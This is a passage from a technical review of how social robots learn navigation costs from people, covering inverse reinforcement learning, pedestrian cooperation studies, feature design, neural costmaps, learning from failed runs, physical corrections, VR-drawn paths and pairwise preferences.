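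Kuderer and colleagues avoided sampling by using the most likely trajectory to represent its whole class. But people wobble as they walk, so the most likely trajectory is smoother and has a lower cost than the average one. Kretzschmar and colleagues found that this approximation made the model produce improbable combinations of passing sides too often.

Sampling is too slow to use while driving, so the robot computes the lowest-cost joint trajectory in each relevant class, picks the most probable class and follows its own part of that trajectory. The other parts are its predictions for the people. It plans ten seconds ahead and replans five times a second, so it can correct a wrong prediction. In one run, the wheelchair predicted that an oncoming pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side, but the pedestrian kept to the other, so the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way. In another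 run, two people side by side blocked a hallway. The wheelchair planned for them to move apart and kept going, and they moved apart.

### How closely the model matches people

Kretzschmar and colleagues used two datasets. For the first, they recorded four people for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 m. The participants read and memorised newspaper articles posted at numbered places, and at a signal they all walked to the next place, so they crossed paths without thinking much about walking. This gave 81 joint trajectories. The second dataset has 71 joint trajectories, each with three to five pedestrians, from 12 minutes of recordings at a hotel entrance.

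Kretzschmar and colleagues tested their model with five-fold cross-validation, fitting it to four fifths of each dataset and predicting the rest. Its predictions were closer to the recorded positions than those of Kuderer and colleagues' version, the social force model and reciprocal velocity obstacles, a rule by which agents share the work of avoiding each other. Its average features were also closer to the recorded ones, but Kretzschmar and colleagues concede that this comparison favours their method, because only theirs optimises the features directly. All the methods were given each walker's final position, which a robot in a corridor does not have.

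They then asked ten people to tell recorded runs from computed ones. Each judge watched 40 animated runs, drawn equally from the recordings and three models. The judges took 68% of the new model's runs for human, compared with 40% for Kuderer and colleagues' version and 35% for the social force model. They recognised only 79% of the real human runs, so 68% is close to the most a model could be expected to score. The test measured only how human the runs looked. The judges saw animations rather than a wheelchair coming towards them, and nobody asked them which runs they would like a robot to imitate.

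The comparison with conventional planning took place in simulation. Kretzschmar and colleagues recorded two pedestrians making way for a third person in a hallway, then replaced the third person with either their model or an A* planner, which searches for the cheapest path through space and time. The A* planner assumed that the pedestrians would keep their current speed and direction. It needed a minimum planned distance from them, and the researchers tried two values. Averages over ten scenarios were:

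| Planner | Closest approach | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned joint model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A*, planned distance 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, planned distance 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

With the small distance, the A* planner nearly touched the pedestrians, and with the large one it spent most of its time stopped. The learned model kept about as much clearance as the A* planner did with the large distance, but moved twice as fast. However, the simulated pedestrians replayed recorded movements of people letting a human through, so they would have stepped aside whatever the robot did. The test therefore could not show whether the model relies too much on people making way.

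### One cost for all, or one each

Gonon and Billard also learn one cost for the whole group, but they use Levine and Koltun's local approximation, which needs no sampling. Their main addition is a feature that anticipates collisions, roughly 1/τ², where τ is the number of seconds until two people would collide if neither changed course. It is near zero when they are on course to miss each other. Two friends strolling side by side therefore score close to zero, while the score for two strangers heading for a collision rises from 0.06 at four seconds before contact to 1 at one second. A cost based on Hall's zones would penalize the friends more than the strangers until the strangers were almost touching.

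Gonon and Billard fitted the weights to 22 scenes of 4.8 seconds each from a shopping mall. With the features scaled to comparable sizes, the weight on anticipated collisions was about 20 times the weight on distance in one version of the model and 7 times in the other. This suggests that pedestrians respond more to where others are heading than to how near they are, contrary to what most hand-written costs assume. However, the weight on anticipated collisions almost disappeared when the researchers smoothed the recorded tracks too little.

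On 99 scenes from a university campus, their predictions were more accurate than Kretzschmar and colleagues' for the first four seconds. After that, the trend favoured the older method, which is given each walker's end point at the start, so its predictions tend to become more accurate again towards the end.

They also used the cost on a robotic wheelchair, which planned jointly for itself and up to three pedestrians in a busy campus corridor. It completed four of five runs of about 15 m. In the other run, the supervisor stopped it as it headed for a gap between two people who were standing too close together, one of whom was distracted. Gonon and Billard blame errors in the wheelchair's sensing and steering, a poor approximation of the new feature at short range, and the wrong assumption that the pedestrian would cooperate. In general, the pedestrians did more than the wheelchair to avoid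 collisions. The wheelchair also sometimes wavered between passing someone on the left and on the right, because the local method does not settle on a side.

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single cost for everyone works in sparse crowds but not in dense ones, because people differ, for example in how cautious or hurried they are. Their method therefore infers a separate reward for each person.

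With separate rewards there is no single total to optimise, so the method searches for an equilibrium, a set of trajectories in which nobody could increase their own reward by changing only their own trajectory. A walker then steps aside only if doing so increases the walker's own reward, for instance because that reward includes a penalty for coming close to others, whereas under a shared cost a walker steps aside whenever this lowers the others' costs by more than it raises the walker's own.

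The fitting procedure starts with initial weights for each person and uses a game solver to compute the resulting trajectories. It compares one person's features in these trajectories with the recorded ones, adjusts that person's weights, and moves on to the next person, continuing until the weights settle. The calculation fails when people walk straight ahead at a steady speed, because the approximated cost then has almost no curvature. Chandra and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the matrix that describes the randomness of each person's choices, which makes the result somewhat less accurate.

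In the 2024 version of the paper, the average prediction error at a busy campus crossing was 0.26 m, compared with 0.29 m for the best neural network predictors and 0.40 m for an IRL method that used one objective for everyone. Chandra and colleagues call the improvement over the IRL method more than twofold, but the error fell by about a third. The data are also a weak test of how people react to each other, because the researchers recombined the 20 tracks left after filtering into 500 scenes of three people, who may never have encountered each other. They did not test the learned rewards on a robot, which would have to estimate a stranger's reward weights within seconds.

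Other researchers also model the interaction as a game and infer costs from observed behavior. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) and *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) both tested their methods on groups of five simulated agents. A game solver steered the agents around the robot, so coordination was built into the tests.

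### Do people cooperate with robots?

Kretzschmar and colleagues assume that people move in a way that lets everyone reach their destination as comfortably as possible. They consider this assumption reasonable in an office but expect it to fail in an evacuation. Their training data, however, come from people reacting to other people rather than to a robot.

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016), seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium while a robot crossed their path at walking speed without reacting to them. The volunteers let the robot go first in 58% of 243 trials. In 29% of trials, they had been on course to pass first but gave way, and they never switched from second to first. Vassallo and colleagues suspect that the volunteers saw the heavy metal robot as dangerous or could not tell what it would do. Earlier studies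 of two people crossing had found that the order is almost always clear 2.5 m before they meet, and that the person who passes second adjusts more.

On the street, people seem to yield to robots too. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside delivery robots that had operated there for more than a year. People consistently had to give way. The robots rarely moved to avoid them and often used a car horn sound or a recorded request to clear the path. *Walking with Robots* (2026) mentions earlier studies that found other responses. Passers-by in Tallinn freed delivery robots from snow, and children got in a robot's way because they had discovered they could play with its sensors.

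In the most direct test, by contrast, the robot did more than the people to avoid collisions. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people, in pairs, built towers of blocks at tables around a space 3.5 m square while a robot drove between the same tables. Half took part in Michigan with a slim 25 kg robot, and half in Toulouse with a bulky 227 kg one. The researchers measured how much each party's movements helped to avoid a coming collision, with negative values for movements that made it more direct. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04, so on average the people there did not cooperate.

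Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which differed only in how it predicted people. One version used CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robot share the work of avoiding each other equally. In Michigan, its predictions were off by 1.51 m on average, worse than assuming everyone would stand still (1.44 m). In Toulouse, they were about as accurate as assuming people would keep their speed and direction. Participants felt more discomfort with CoHAN than with either of these simple predictions. A neural network trained on pedestrian recordings did better and made people's movements smoother than the simple predictions did, but people and robot together got more done when the robot ignored people.

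Some of these results may be specific to the experiment. The participants had a job to finish, they believed the robot was only monitoring them, and it moved at no more than 0.3 m/s. CoHAN also updated its plan 8 times a second, compared with 50 for the simple predictions. Stratton and colleagues think people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but the two sites also differed in other ways.

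The results may seem to conflict because the robots behaved differently. Vassallo and colleagues' robot moved fast and never gave way, and people let it pass, whereas people carried on with their work around Stratton and colleagues' robots, which moved slowly and gave way. If people adjust to how a robot behaves, there may be no fixed level of cooperation for a model to learn. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026), the robot classifies each pedestrian as cooperative or not as it drives, but the tests were in simulation, where uncooperative pedestrians do not react to the robot at all.

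A joint cost could also allow for unequal cooperation by giving the person's effort its own weight, w. In the swerving example, the robot would then move w/(1 + w) of the metre and the person the rest. With w = 1 they share it equally, and with w = 3 the robot moves 75 cm. If w were fitted to data from the streets of Seoul, it would be close to zero, because people did nearly all the moving, and a robot that used it would drive straight on. This weight might accurately predict what those pedestrians would do, but the planner would also use it to decide how much their inconvenience counts, even though they had little choice about stepping aside.

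## Which design choices decide what cost the robot learns?

When Kretzschmar and colleagues chose their features, they also decided that the robot's effort counts as much as a pedestrian's. Every learned cost depends on similar decisions made before learning starts, about what to measure, which planner generates the alternatives to the demonstrated paths, how the measurements combine into a cost, and whose behaviour counts as a demonstration.

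### Which features go in

In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (2010), Henry, Vollmer and colleagues tried to make a robot move with a crowd instead of cutting across it. They divided the floor into cells and described each step from one cell to the next by 17 features. One is the distance covered. Four represent levels of crowd density, and only the one that matches the next cell's density equals 1. The other 12 combine four ranges of crowd direction, relative to the robot's, with three ranges of crowd speed. Splitting density into levels gives each level its own weight, so a weighted sum of the features can express that people hardly mind a half-full cell but strongly avoid a packed one.

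The demonstrations came from a crowd simulator whose pedestrians minimise their own cost. The learned weights were low for moving the same way as nearby people and much higher for moving in other directions. Over six runs, the robot's path deviated from a simulated pedestrian's path by about a third less, on average, than the shortest path did. In a layout absent from training, with three streams of people, the robot joined a stream heading in its direction. But the shortest path ignores people, so the comparison supports including crowd features without showing which ones the robot needs.

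Kim and Pineau, in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the data remove features. An expert drove their robotic wheelchair among people while a depth camera measured four properties of each cell ahead: the density of people, their speed, their direction and the distance to the goal. Each property has three levels, which gives 12 weights. The method chooses the weights that maximise

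L(θ) − κ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ₁₂|)

where L is the log-likelihood of the driver's choices and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight moves away from zero only if this raises the log-likelihood by more than κ per unit of weight. Features that explain little therefore end up with a weight of exactly zero, and the robot no longer has to measure them. Typical weights were:

| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
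|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from direction | −2.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Density | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Distance to goal | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk is high if people are moving into the cell from a neighbouring one and low if the people in it are leaving. Suppose the wheelchair can enter either a crowded cell that people are leaving or an empty cell that someone is about to enter, both far from the goal. Adding the weights for density, direction and distance to the goal gives a cost of 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0 for the crowded cell and −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8 for the empty one, so the wheelchair heads for the crowded cell. The gap between the highest and lowest weight is 4.0 for direction, 2.2 for density and 0.7 for distance to the goal. Direction therefore affects the cost most, which agrees with what Gonon and Billard found in recordings of mall pedestrians.

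These weights affected how the wheelchair moved when a pedestrian crossed its path from the right. A planner based on the dynamic window approach steered away from the pedestrian's current position, which put the wheelchair in the pedestrian's way, and it often had to stop. The learned planner steered towards that position and passed behind the pedestrian. Over ten runs each, the closest approach averaged 1.50 m with the learned cost, 1.49 m with a human driver and 0.75 m with the dynamic window planner.

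All three speed weights are zero. Kim and Pineau suggest that people in a crowd walk at similar speeds, so speed carries little information. The wheelchair also ran at a constant speed during training, so the recordings could not show the driver slowing down in response to a fast walker. Under either explanation, the zeros are weak evidence that people don't care about speed.

Evidence from people's judgements suggests the opposite, at least for the robot's own speed. In *Analyzing the relevance of features for a social navigation task*, Ramon-Vigo, Perez-Higueras and colleagues asked four observers to watch through the camera of a telepresence robot (a screen on wheels that a distant user steers) as it approached someone in a room with two other people. The observers held down a key whenever they thought the robot was misbehaving. They believed it was autonomous, but a hidden operator was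 driving it and sometimes behaved badly on purpose. Using data from 48 drives, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the key presses from different sets of features.

In one arrangement of the bystanders, a classifier with four features describing the robot's position and motion relative to the nearest person had accuracies of 67% for bad behaviour and 87% for acceptable behaviour on drives away from the person. Adding the robot's own speed and turning rate raised them to 94% and 93%. The improvement was smaller for drives towards the person, where the accuracies were already 93% and 90%. The importance of the other features also depended on the direction of the drive. Leaving out the relative orientation of robot and person lowered both accuracies to below 80% for drives towards the person, whereas leaving out the angle to the person caused the largest loss for drives away. A single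 classifier for all situations failed, with accuracies of 46% and 19%.

The figures probably overstate how useful the speed features are. An operator who misbehaves on purpose is likely to drive too fast or turn abruptly, so these features may partly detect that the operator is acting. The observers also watched on a screen instead of having the robot approach them. Still, the failure of the single classifier suggests that a robot may need to recognise what kind of situation it is in before any fixed set of weights is useful.

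Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, pointed out that researchers had mostly chosen features ad hoc. They built a software framework for comparing feature sets and used it to test several sets with two IRL methods in large simulations, scoring the results on objective and subjective measures. In a simulation, researchers can test every feature set on exactly the same crowd, which is impossible in a real corridor. However, simulated pedestrians follow rules written by a programmer, and features that resemble those rules are likely to do well whether or not real people care about them.

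### Which planner supplies the alternatives

IRL compares the demonstrations with the paths a planner produces under the current weights, so the cost it learns depends on the planner. *Social navigation of autonomous robots in populated environments* (Pérez-Higueras, 2018) combined learning from demonstrations with planners that sample random positions on the floor. One of these, RRT* (the optimal version of the rapidly-exploring random tree), connects each sampled position to a growing tree of paths from the robot and reroutes branches whenever a new position offers a lower-cost path. The longer it runs, the closer its best path comes to the lowest-cost one.

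The RTIRL learning procedure follows maximum entropy IRL except at the step that sums over all paths. At that step, it runs the planner several times with the current weights and uses the average features of the resulting paths as the expected features E[f]. This avoids both the grid and the sum, and the robot can later drive with the same planner used for learning.

However, the planner's paths differ from run to run because its time is limited, which is unrelated to why people's paths differ. In the earlier example of ten passes, the weights learned by maximum entropy IRL made one unit of intrusion cost as much as three seconds. Suppose RTIRL starts from those weights and the planner always has time to find the lowest-cost pass. The planner then returns pass B every time. B takes 9 seconds, while the demonstrations average 9.2, so the updates lower the time weight until one unit of intrusion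 costs as much as four seconds, where B ties with the slower pass C. The fit then hovers around this value, provided the procedure rescales the weights to a constant sum after every step. Without rescaling, both weights would shrink towards zero, the only point at which all three passes tie. The trade-off changes by a third, with the same demonstrations and features, because the model of the demonstrator no longer includes any randomness.

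The planner should also start from what the demonstrator knew. If someone turns into a packed aisle because a shelf hid the crowd, a method that assumes full knowledge would wrongly count the turn as evidence that the person likes crowds. Henry and colleagues assumed that a person sees only the few surrounding cells, expects typical densities elsewhere, and replans every few steps. At each moment of a demonstration, their method updates its estimate of what the person knows and expects, then compares only the next few steps with what the cost predicts. The robot also has a limited view when it drives. It uses a Gaussian process to combine its latest observations with the usual pattern of traffic and estimate the traffic in parts of the building it cannot see.

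On a real robot, the learned cost is often only one part of the planning software. Kim and Pineau's wheelchair uses it only when the camera detects a dense cell within about 4 m, and otherwise follows the shortest route on its map. A hand-written rule can also stop the wheelchair when something is too close, for instance within 1 m. They tested the whole system in a busy university hallway, where someone sitting in the wheelchair could take over. That person issued 18% of the commands when the wheelchair used the learned cost and 68% when it used the dynamic window planner, which tended to get stuck in the crowd. The learned-cost system used a depth camera and the other used a laser scanner, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the learned weights.

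### Readable weights or a flexible network

If the cost is a weighted sum of 12 terms, an engineer can read the weights, see that the robot ignores people's speed, and change that if it seems unwise. But a weighted sum can't represent some preferences. Suppose demonstrators keep 1.2 m away from people in an empty hall but accept 0.5 m in a crowd. A cost that adds a term for closeness to a term for density gives the same penalty for a given distance at every density, so it cannot reproduce both habits. It needs a separate closeness weight for each level of density.

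Henry and colleagues gave each combination of direction and speed its own weight, so they needed 12 weights instead of the seven that separate terms would have required. Combining these with the four levels of density would give 48. Each weight would still have a clear meaning, but the demonstrations would contain few examples of many combinations, and a person would find it harder to interpret all 48 weights together. A neural network learns such combinations without an engineer listing them.

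Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, trained a network of this kind with Wulfmeier and colleagues' deep version of maximum entropy IRL. They used data from a shopping mall in Osaka, where sensors above head height had tracked about 3.25 million pedestrians over 92 days. They divided the area within 5 m of a walker into ten sectors and recorded whether each contained anyone, and how fast and in which direction those people were moving. The network takes 75 inputs, which are these sector measurements, the density, the distance to the goal and a constant. It has two hidden layers of 4,096 and 2,048 units, and about 8.7 million adjustable parameters.

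The trained network correctly predicted 96.6% of single steps. Over whole walks, which lasted 16 seconds on average, the simulated pedestrian was 0.40 m from the recorded position on average and 0.81 m away at the end, although the simulation was given the destination and the number of steps. The simulation also reproduced some familiar patterns. In one case, four people walking together split into pairs to let two others through and then closed up again, with no programmed rule for doing so.

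Fahad and colleagues did not fit a weighted sum to the same data, so their experiment does not show that the network was necessary. They compared their errors with published figures for other methods on other datasets, and warned that this comparison could not establish which method was better. They also chose the network's 75 inputs by hand. The network could combine these inputs freely, but it had no information about anything else, such as walls and other static obstacles.

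*Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino) gives a more direct comparison. A person steered a robot by remote control past people who were standing still, trying to be considerate, and produced 300 paths. The researchers used 250 for learning and 50 for testing, and repeated this with three different splits. Two IRL methods, RTIRL and RLT, learned weights for five features: the distance to the goal, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and three bell-shaped costs in front of, behind and to one side of each person. RLT looks for weights that give the demonstrated path a lower cost than the alternatives by a margin.

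Their own method used no such features. A convolutional network with about 100,000 parameters received a greyscale image of the surrounding 10 by 10 m, with obstacles, people and the goal in different shades, and learned to mark the demonstrated path on it. RRT* then used the network's output as a costmap. It sampled 70% of its random positions from the marked area and the other 30% from the whole floor, so that it could still find a path if the prediction was wrong.

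All three methods produced paths about equally close to the held-out demonstrations. The five features were therefore good enough for people standing still, and the choice between the two IRL methods made little difference. The network required no hand-designed features, but in two of the three splits its paths matched the demonstrations less well on the five features than the IRL paths did. Two paths can run close together and still differ in how much they intrude on someone's space, so the distance between them does not fully measure how considerate a path is.

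The network's costmap is also less reusable than a learned cost, because it marks a likely route to one goal and gives little information about the rest of the floor. If a trolley blocks that route, RRT* can still find a path without collisions, but the map barely distinguishes a considerate detour from a rude one. The five weights would still apply to every detour. When two routes were equally reasonable, the network sometimes marked both, and the planner took the shorter one.

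Readable weights can mislead too. Their size depends on the units of the features, and when two features nearly always change together, as time and intrusion did in the three-pass example, different pairs of weights predict almost the same choices. It is therefore safest to read a weight as a feature's importance when the demonstrations include cases where only that feature changed. With a network, an engineer can only try out situations and see what it does. A weighted sum may be the better choice for a hospital robot, even if it predicts slightly less well, because someone may have to explain why the robot drove between a nurse and a patient.

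### Whose demonstrations count

| | Demonstrations | Adjustable numbers | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | Simulated pedestrians | 17 | A simulated pedestrian's path |
| Kim and Pineau | 17 drives of 1 to 3 minutes by an expert | 12 | A human driver's distances and times |
| Fahad and colleagues | 10 million steps by people in a mall | About 8.7 million | Recorded walks |
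| Pérez-Higueras and colleagues | 250 remote-controlled drives | 5 for IRL, about 100,000 for the network | Held-out drives |

In each case, the researchers measured how closely the result resembled human behaviour, so a robot that perfectly copied an inconsiderate driver would get a perfect score. None of them asked the people near the robot what they thought of it. Kim and Pineau define a path as socially adaptive if it is like one that a human would plan in similar conditions. They expect pedestrians to be more comfortable with such a path, but they did not test this.

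Recordings of pedestrians are plentiful, but they show what people do when walking for their own purposes. Recordings of people steering a robot show what they think the robot should do, but are much scarcer. Ordinary IRL treats both kinds of recordings as examples to match, even when the demonstrator was distracted or rude.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, make use of bad examples. Someone labels each run as a success or a failure, which is much easier than writing a cost function, and a non-expert can stage failures in a simulator where no one gets hurt. Their method learns a reward whose averages match those of the successful runs, as in other forms of maximum entropy IRL. It then adds a second weight to each feature:

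v = (m − m_F) / β

Here m_F is the feature's average in the failed runs, m is the robot's current average from the same starting points, and β controls how strongly failures count. Suppose intrusion averaged 0.8 in the failed runs and the robot's average is 0.3. With β = 1, intrusion gets an extra reward weight of −0.5, which pushes the robot further away from people. If the failed runs took as long as the robot's, the extra weight on travel time is zero. A run can therefore count as a failure because of one feature without its other features being penalized. The method starts with a large β, which makes it almost ignore the failures, and lowers β step by step because large early corrections could make the weights swing back and forth.

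The formula rewards the robot for moving further from the average of the failed runs, in whichever direction it already differs. If the robot froze far from everybody in the failed runs, with an average intrusion of 0.1, a robot at 0.3 gets an extra reward for intruding, and only the requirement to match the successful runs limits this. Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, on data from a real telepresence robot and on a standard decision problem about a factory. The method learned faster and generalised better than the same kind of IRL without failures, especially when there were few successful demonstrations.

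Designers could also rank demonstrations by how people nearby react, without anyone labelling them. A drive in which pedestrians suddenly stop or speed up would rank below one in which they walk on steadily, and the learned cost function should then assign the first drive a higher cost. This brings bystanders into the training data, but only through their movements, which can be misleading. Someone may stop because their phone rang, and where people have learned to step aside early, as on the streets of Seoul, an inconsiderate robot would look good.

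When demonstrations are few, the number of adjustable parameters matters more. Kim and Pineau could learn from less than an hour of driving because they had only 12 weights and removed the unnecessary ones. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues trained a network on 250 demonstrations, which they call very few. It probably helped that each demonstration provided a target for every one of the picture's 40,000 pixels, and that RRT* could correct a poor prediction.

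Deep IRL has more trouble with places that appear neither in the demonstrations nor in the predicted paths, because there is no direct evidence about them and the network may give them almost any value. With only a few demonstrations, most of the floor lacks direct evidence. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a smooth version of the method, which learns a reward map from people's trajectories and the shape of the surroundings and aims to extrapolate beyond a handful of expert demonstrations. Smoothing means assuming that neighbouring places have similar rewards. This is reasonable in the middle of a corridor but doubtful at the edge of a queue, where half a metre can separate waiting from pushing in.

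### Queues and conversations

Some social rules depend on what people are doing together, and features that describe single people can capture such a rule only by coincidence. The hills of cost that Pérez-Higueras and colleagues gave their IRL methods provide an example. Suppose the hill in front of a person has a spread of 1.2 m and the one behind has a spread of 0.8 m. If two people talk face to face, 2.6 m apart, a robot midway between them is 1.3 m in front of each, where the front hill has a height of 0.56. If they stand back to back at the same distance, the robot is 1.3 m behind each, where the rear hill has a height of 0.27. If the front and rear hills have equal weights, driving between the two people has about twice the cost when they are talking face to face, although the cost function has no feature for conversations.

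This seems to work on a real robot. RTIRL's developers trained a cost of this kind on drives that a person steered past people standing still, then tested it on a telepresence robot in a room of about 4.6 by 7.6 m. When two people stood talking in the middle, the robot went around them, while a standard planner drove into the space between them. When the two faced the walls instead, both planners took similar paths. Each planner made four runs in each arrangement. The same cost would send the robot around two strangers who happened to face each other. It might also let the robot through a group sitting side by side on opposite benches if the tracker got their orientations wrong.

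This coincidence does not hold for queues. In the pharmacy example, the front hill has a height of 0.56 where the robot would cut in, 1.3 m ahead of the first person, and the rear hill has a height of 0.61 where it would wait, 0.8 m behind the last person. With equal weights, cutting in therefore has a slightly lower cost. A front weight 10% higher than the rear weight would reverse this, but if the robot cut in at 1.6 m, where the front hill's height is only 0.41, the front weight would have to be about 1.5 times the rear weight. Demonstrations of queuing could change the weights that much, but this would also change how the robot passes people everywhere else.

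A more direct solution is to train a network to recognise queues and conversations and raise the cost of the cells that the robot should avoid. An ordinary planner can then handle the rest of the drive, and the costs change only where the network detects such a situation. Whoever produces the training maps decides how the robot should treat people in a queue. When an engineer marks the forbidden cells by hand, that decision is the engineer's, and the network learns only to recognise the queue. Demonstrators make the decision if the maps come from their demonstrations. In both cases, the people in the queue have a say only if someone asks them.

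## How do corrections, comparisons and answers from people teach a cost?

In most of the methods so far, the people near the robot contributed either recordings of how they walked or nothing. People can also teach the robot directly by pushing it, drawing its path, choosing between two paths or answering questions about a scene. Each kind of response requires its own assumption about what it reveals about the person's cost function.

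### Pushing the robot aside

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) asked people to show a robot how to pass them by pushing it. Thirteen participants, aged 21 to 63, each stood in the middle of a university hallway in Freiburg while the robot drove towards them at 0.4 m/s. A sensor between the robot's base and its outer shell measured how hard they pushed and in which direction. The controller converted the push into a sideways or forward velocity and added it to the robot's own. The robot kept drifting back towards its planned path, so someone who wanted more room had to keep pushing.

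Kollmitz (2021), in *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments*, gives the cost that these pushes trained. With the sign reversed from her reward function, each step from one cell of the floor to the next costs

a · (length of the step) + b · d² + p · exp(−σr²)

where d is the distance from the shortest route and r the distance from the person. The a and b terms keep the robot on a short, direct route, and b also affects how early it starts to swerve. The last term is a round hill of cost around the person, with height p and a width set by σ. Because σ is inside the exponential, the cost is not a weighted sum, but maximum entropy IRL still works if the derivative of the cost with respect to each of the four parameters takes the place of the features.

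Each participant corrected two runs, and the software fitted the parameters in under two minutes on a laptop. The robot then drove two more runs on paths drawn from the learned model, the participant corrected those too, and the software refitted the parameters. Finally, each participant experienced three runs that they could not influence, in random order. One followed the learned cost, one replayed a path the participant had steered with a joystick, and one only avoided obstacles.

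All 13 participants rated plain obstacle avoidance as too close. Most rated the other two paths as comfortable, but many also rated them as rather too close, especially the learned ones. Yet the participants had approved their own joystick paths earlier in the same session. Kollmitz suggests that people tolerate a smaller distance when they know they can intervene. She also observed that participants put up with slightly unpleasant behaviour before they pushed the robot. Some did not touch it in the second round and later said it had come too close.

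This is a problem because the method treats an uncorrected run as a demonstration of what the person wanted. In the corridor example from the beginning, a person with a closeness weight of 5 has a cost of 14.0 for the direct pass and 13.5 for the wide one. If the effort of pushing the robot adds 1 to the cost, the person will let the direct pass happen. The method then infers that they preferred it, which implies a closeness weight below 4. The learned cost is therefore biased towards what the robot already planned to do. A method could allow for this by assuming only that an uncorrected path was not bad enough to be worth a push.

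Pushing the robot was easy. When participants steered it around two traffic cones, all of them finished within 25 seconds by pushing, whereas half of those with little joystick experience took more than 30 seconds with the joystick. However, three of the 13 participants disliked pushing the robot, and two felt uncomfortable doing it. The cost also does not account for time, so a robot that uses it cannot learn to wait for someone to walk past.

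### What else a push changes

Kollmitz took the idea from research on robot arms. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that robots should not treat a push as a disturbance and go back to their original plan afterwards, because the push contains information about how to do the task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) derives a rule for updating the weights during the movement. For a cost that is a weighted sum of features, a rule of this kind has the form

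θ ← θ + α · (f(planned path) − f(pushed path))

where α is a small step size. If the push reduces a feature, the weight of that feature goes up.

Suppose the robot in the corridor has weights of 1 on time and 3 on closeness, and plans the direct pass, which takes 10 seconds and has a closeness of 0.8. A person pushes it into the wide pass, which takes 12 seconds and has a closeness of 0.3. With α = 0.1, the closeness weight rises from 3 to 3.05, and the time weight falls from 1 to 0.8. The robot will now accept a detour of 3.8 seconds for an extra metre of space instead of 3 seconds, which is what the person wanted. But most of the change came from the time weight. If the cost also has a term for energy use, the robot will now drive more slowly in empty corridors too, although the person only wanted more room.

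When a person pushes a robot to correct it, the robot can also learn changes the person did not intend. *Physical Interaction as Communication* calls this unintended learning and explains that it happens because a correction does not isolate what the person is trying to change. One remedy is to let each push change only one weight in the cost, but the software then has to guess which weight the person meant.

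Several pushes can also form a single correction. Someone might push the robot away as it approaches and back towards the middle of the corridor once it has passed, so that it follows a wide arc around them. If the robot learned from each push separately, the second would look like a request for less distance and partly cancel the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore uses the whole sequence instead of comparing each correction only with what the robot was doing just before it.

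### Drawing a path in virtual reality

People can push a robot only when it is within reach, but in virtual reality they can shape its whole path. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022), 24 people wore a headset, drew paths on the floor with a handheld controller and set the robot's speed with its trigger. The simulated robot then drove past them along the path, and they could keep that path or draw another. They drew three to five paths for each of four standing positions in a corridor and four in a room, which took about 20 minutes altogether.

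On average, participants kept the robot at least 1.1 m away, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 m, but the shapes of their paths varied much more. User A drew smooth curves that kept the robot in view, and in one position had it approach slowly and speed up only after it had passed. User B sent it along the wall, farther away.

Kollmitz and colleagues inferred a cost, which a planner can minimise. De Heuvel and colleagues instead trained a controller for each person and each environment, using a mixture of reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning. The reinforcement learning reward covers only collisions, reaching the goal and running out of time, so the controller learns the person's preferences entirely from the drawn paths. During training, the controller receives the reward for reaching the goal only on those paths. Otherwise it would tend to take the shortest route at full speed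 and barely avoid the person.

Kollmitz's four parameters could not represent either user's habit. Her cost is circular around a person, so it is the same in front of them as behind them at a given distance, and no term attracts the robot to a wall. The controller does not have these limits, but when de Heuvel and colleagues placed the goal somewhere new in the room, it sometimes drove in the demonstrated style first and turned towards the goal only once it was near the goal. A planner with a learned cost would have weighed that detour against its benefit.

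In virtual reality, participants rated their personal controller as more comfortable than both a planner based on the dynamic window approach and one with a hand-written social cost. Everyone saw the three in the same order, with the personal controller last, which de Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the ratings. Participants may also have recognised their own paths.

### Choosing between two paths

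A preference comparison requires no steering or drawing. A person sees two robot paths, A and B, and says which is better. The standard model of the answer, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(A) − C(B)))

This is the maximum entropy model with only two paths, after dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C(A)). The sum over all paths therefore has two terms, and nobody has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind.

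The formula also works in reverse. If a share P of the answers favours A, the cost gap must be

C(B) − C(A) = ln(P / (1 − P))

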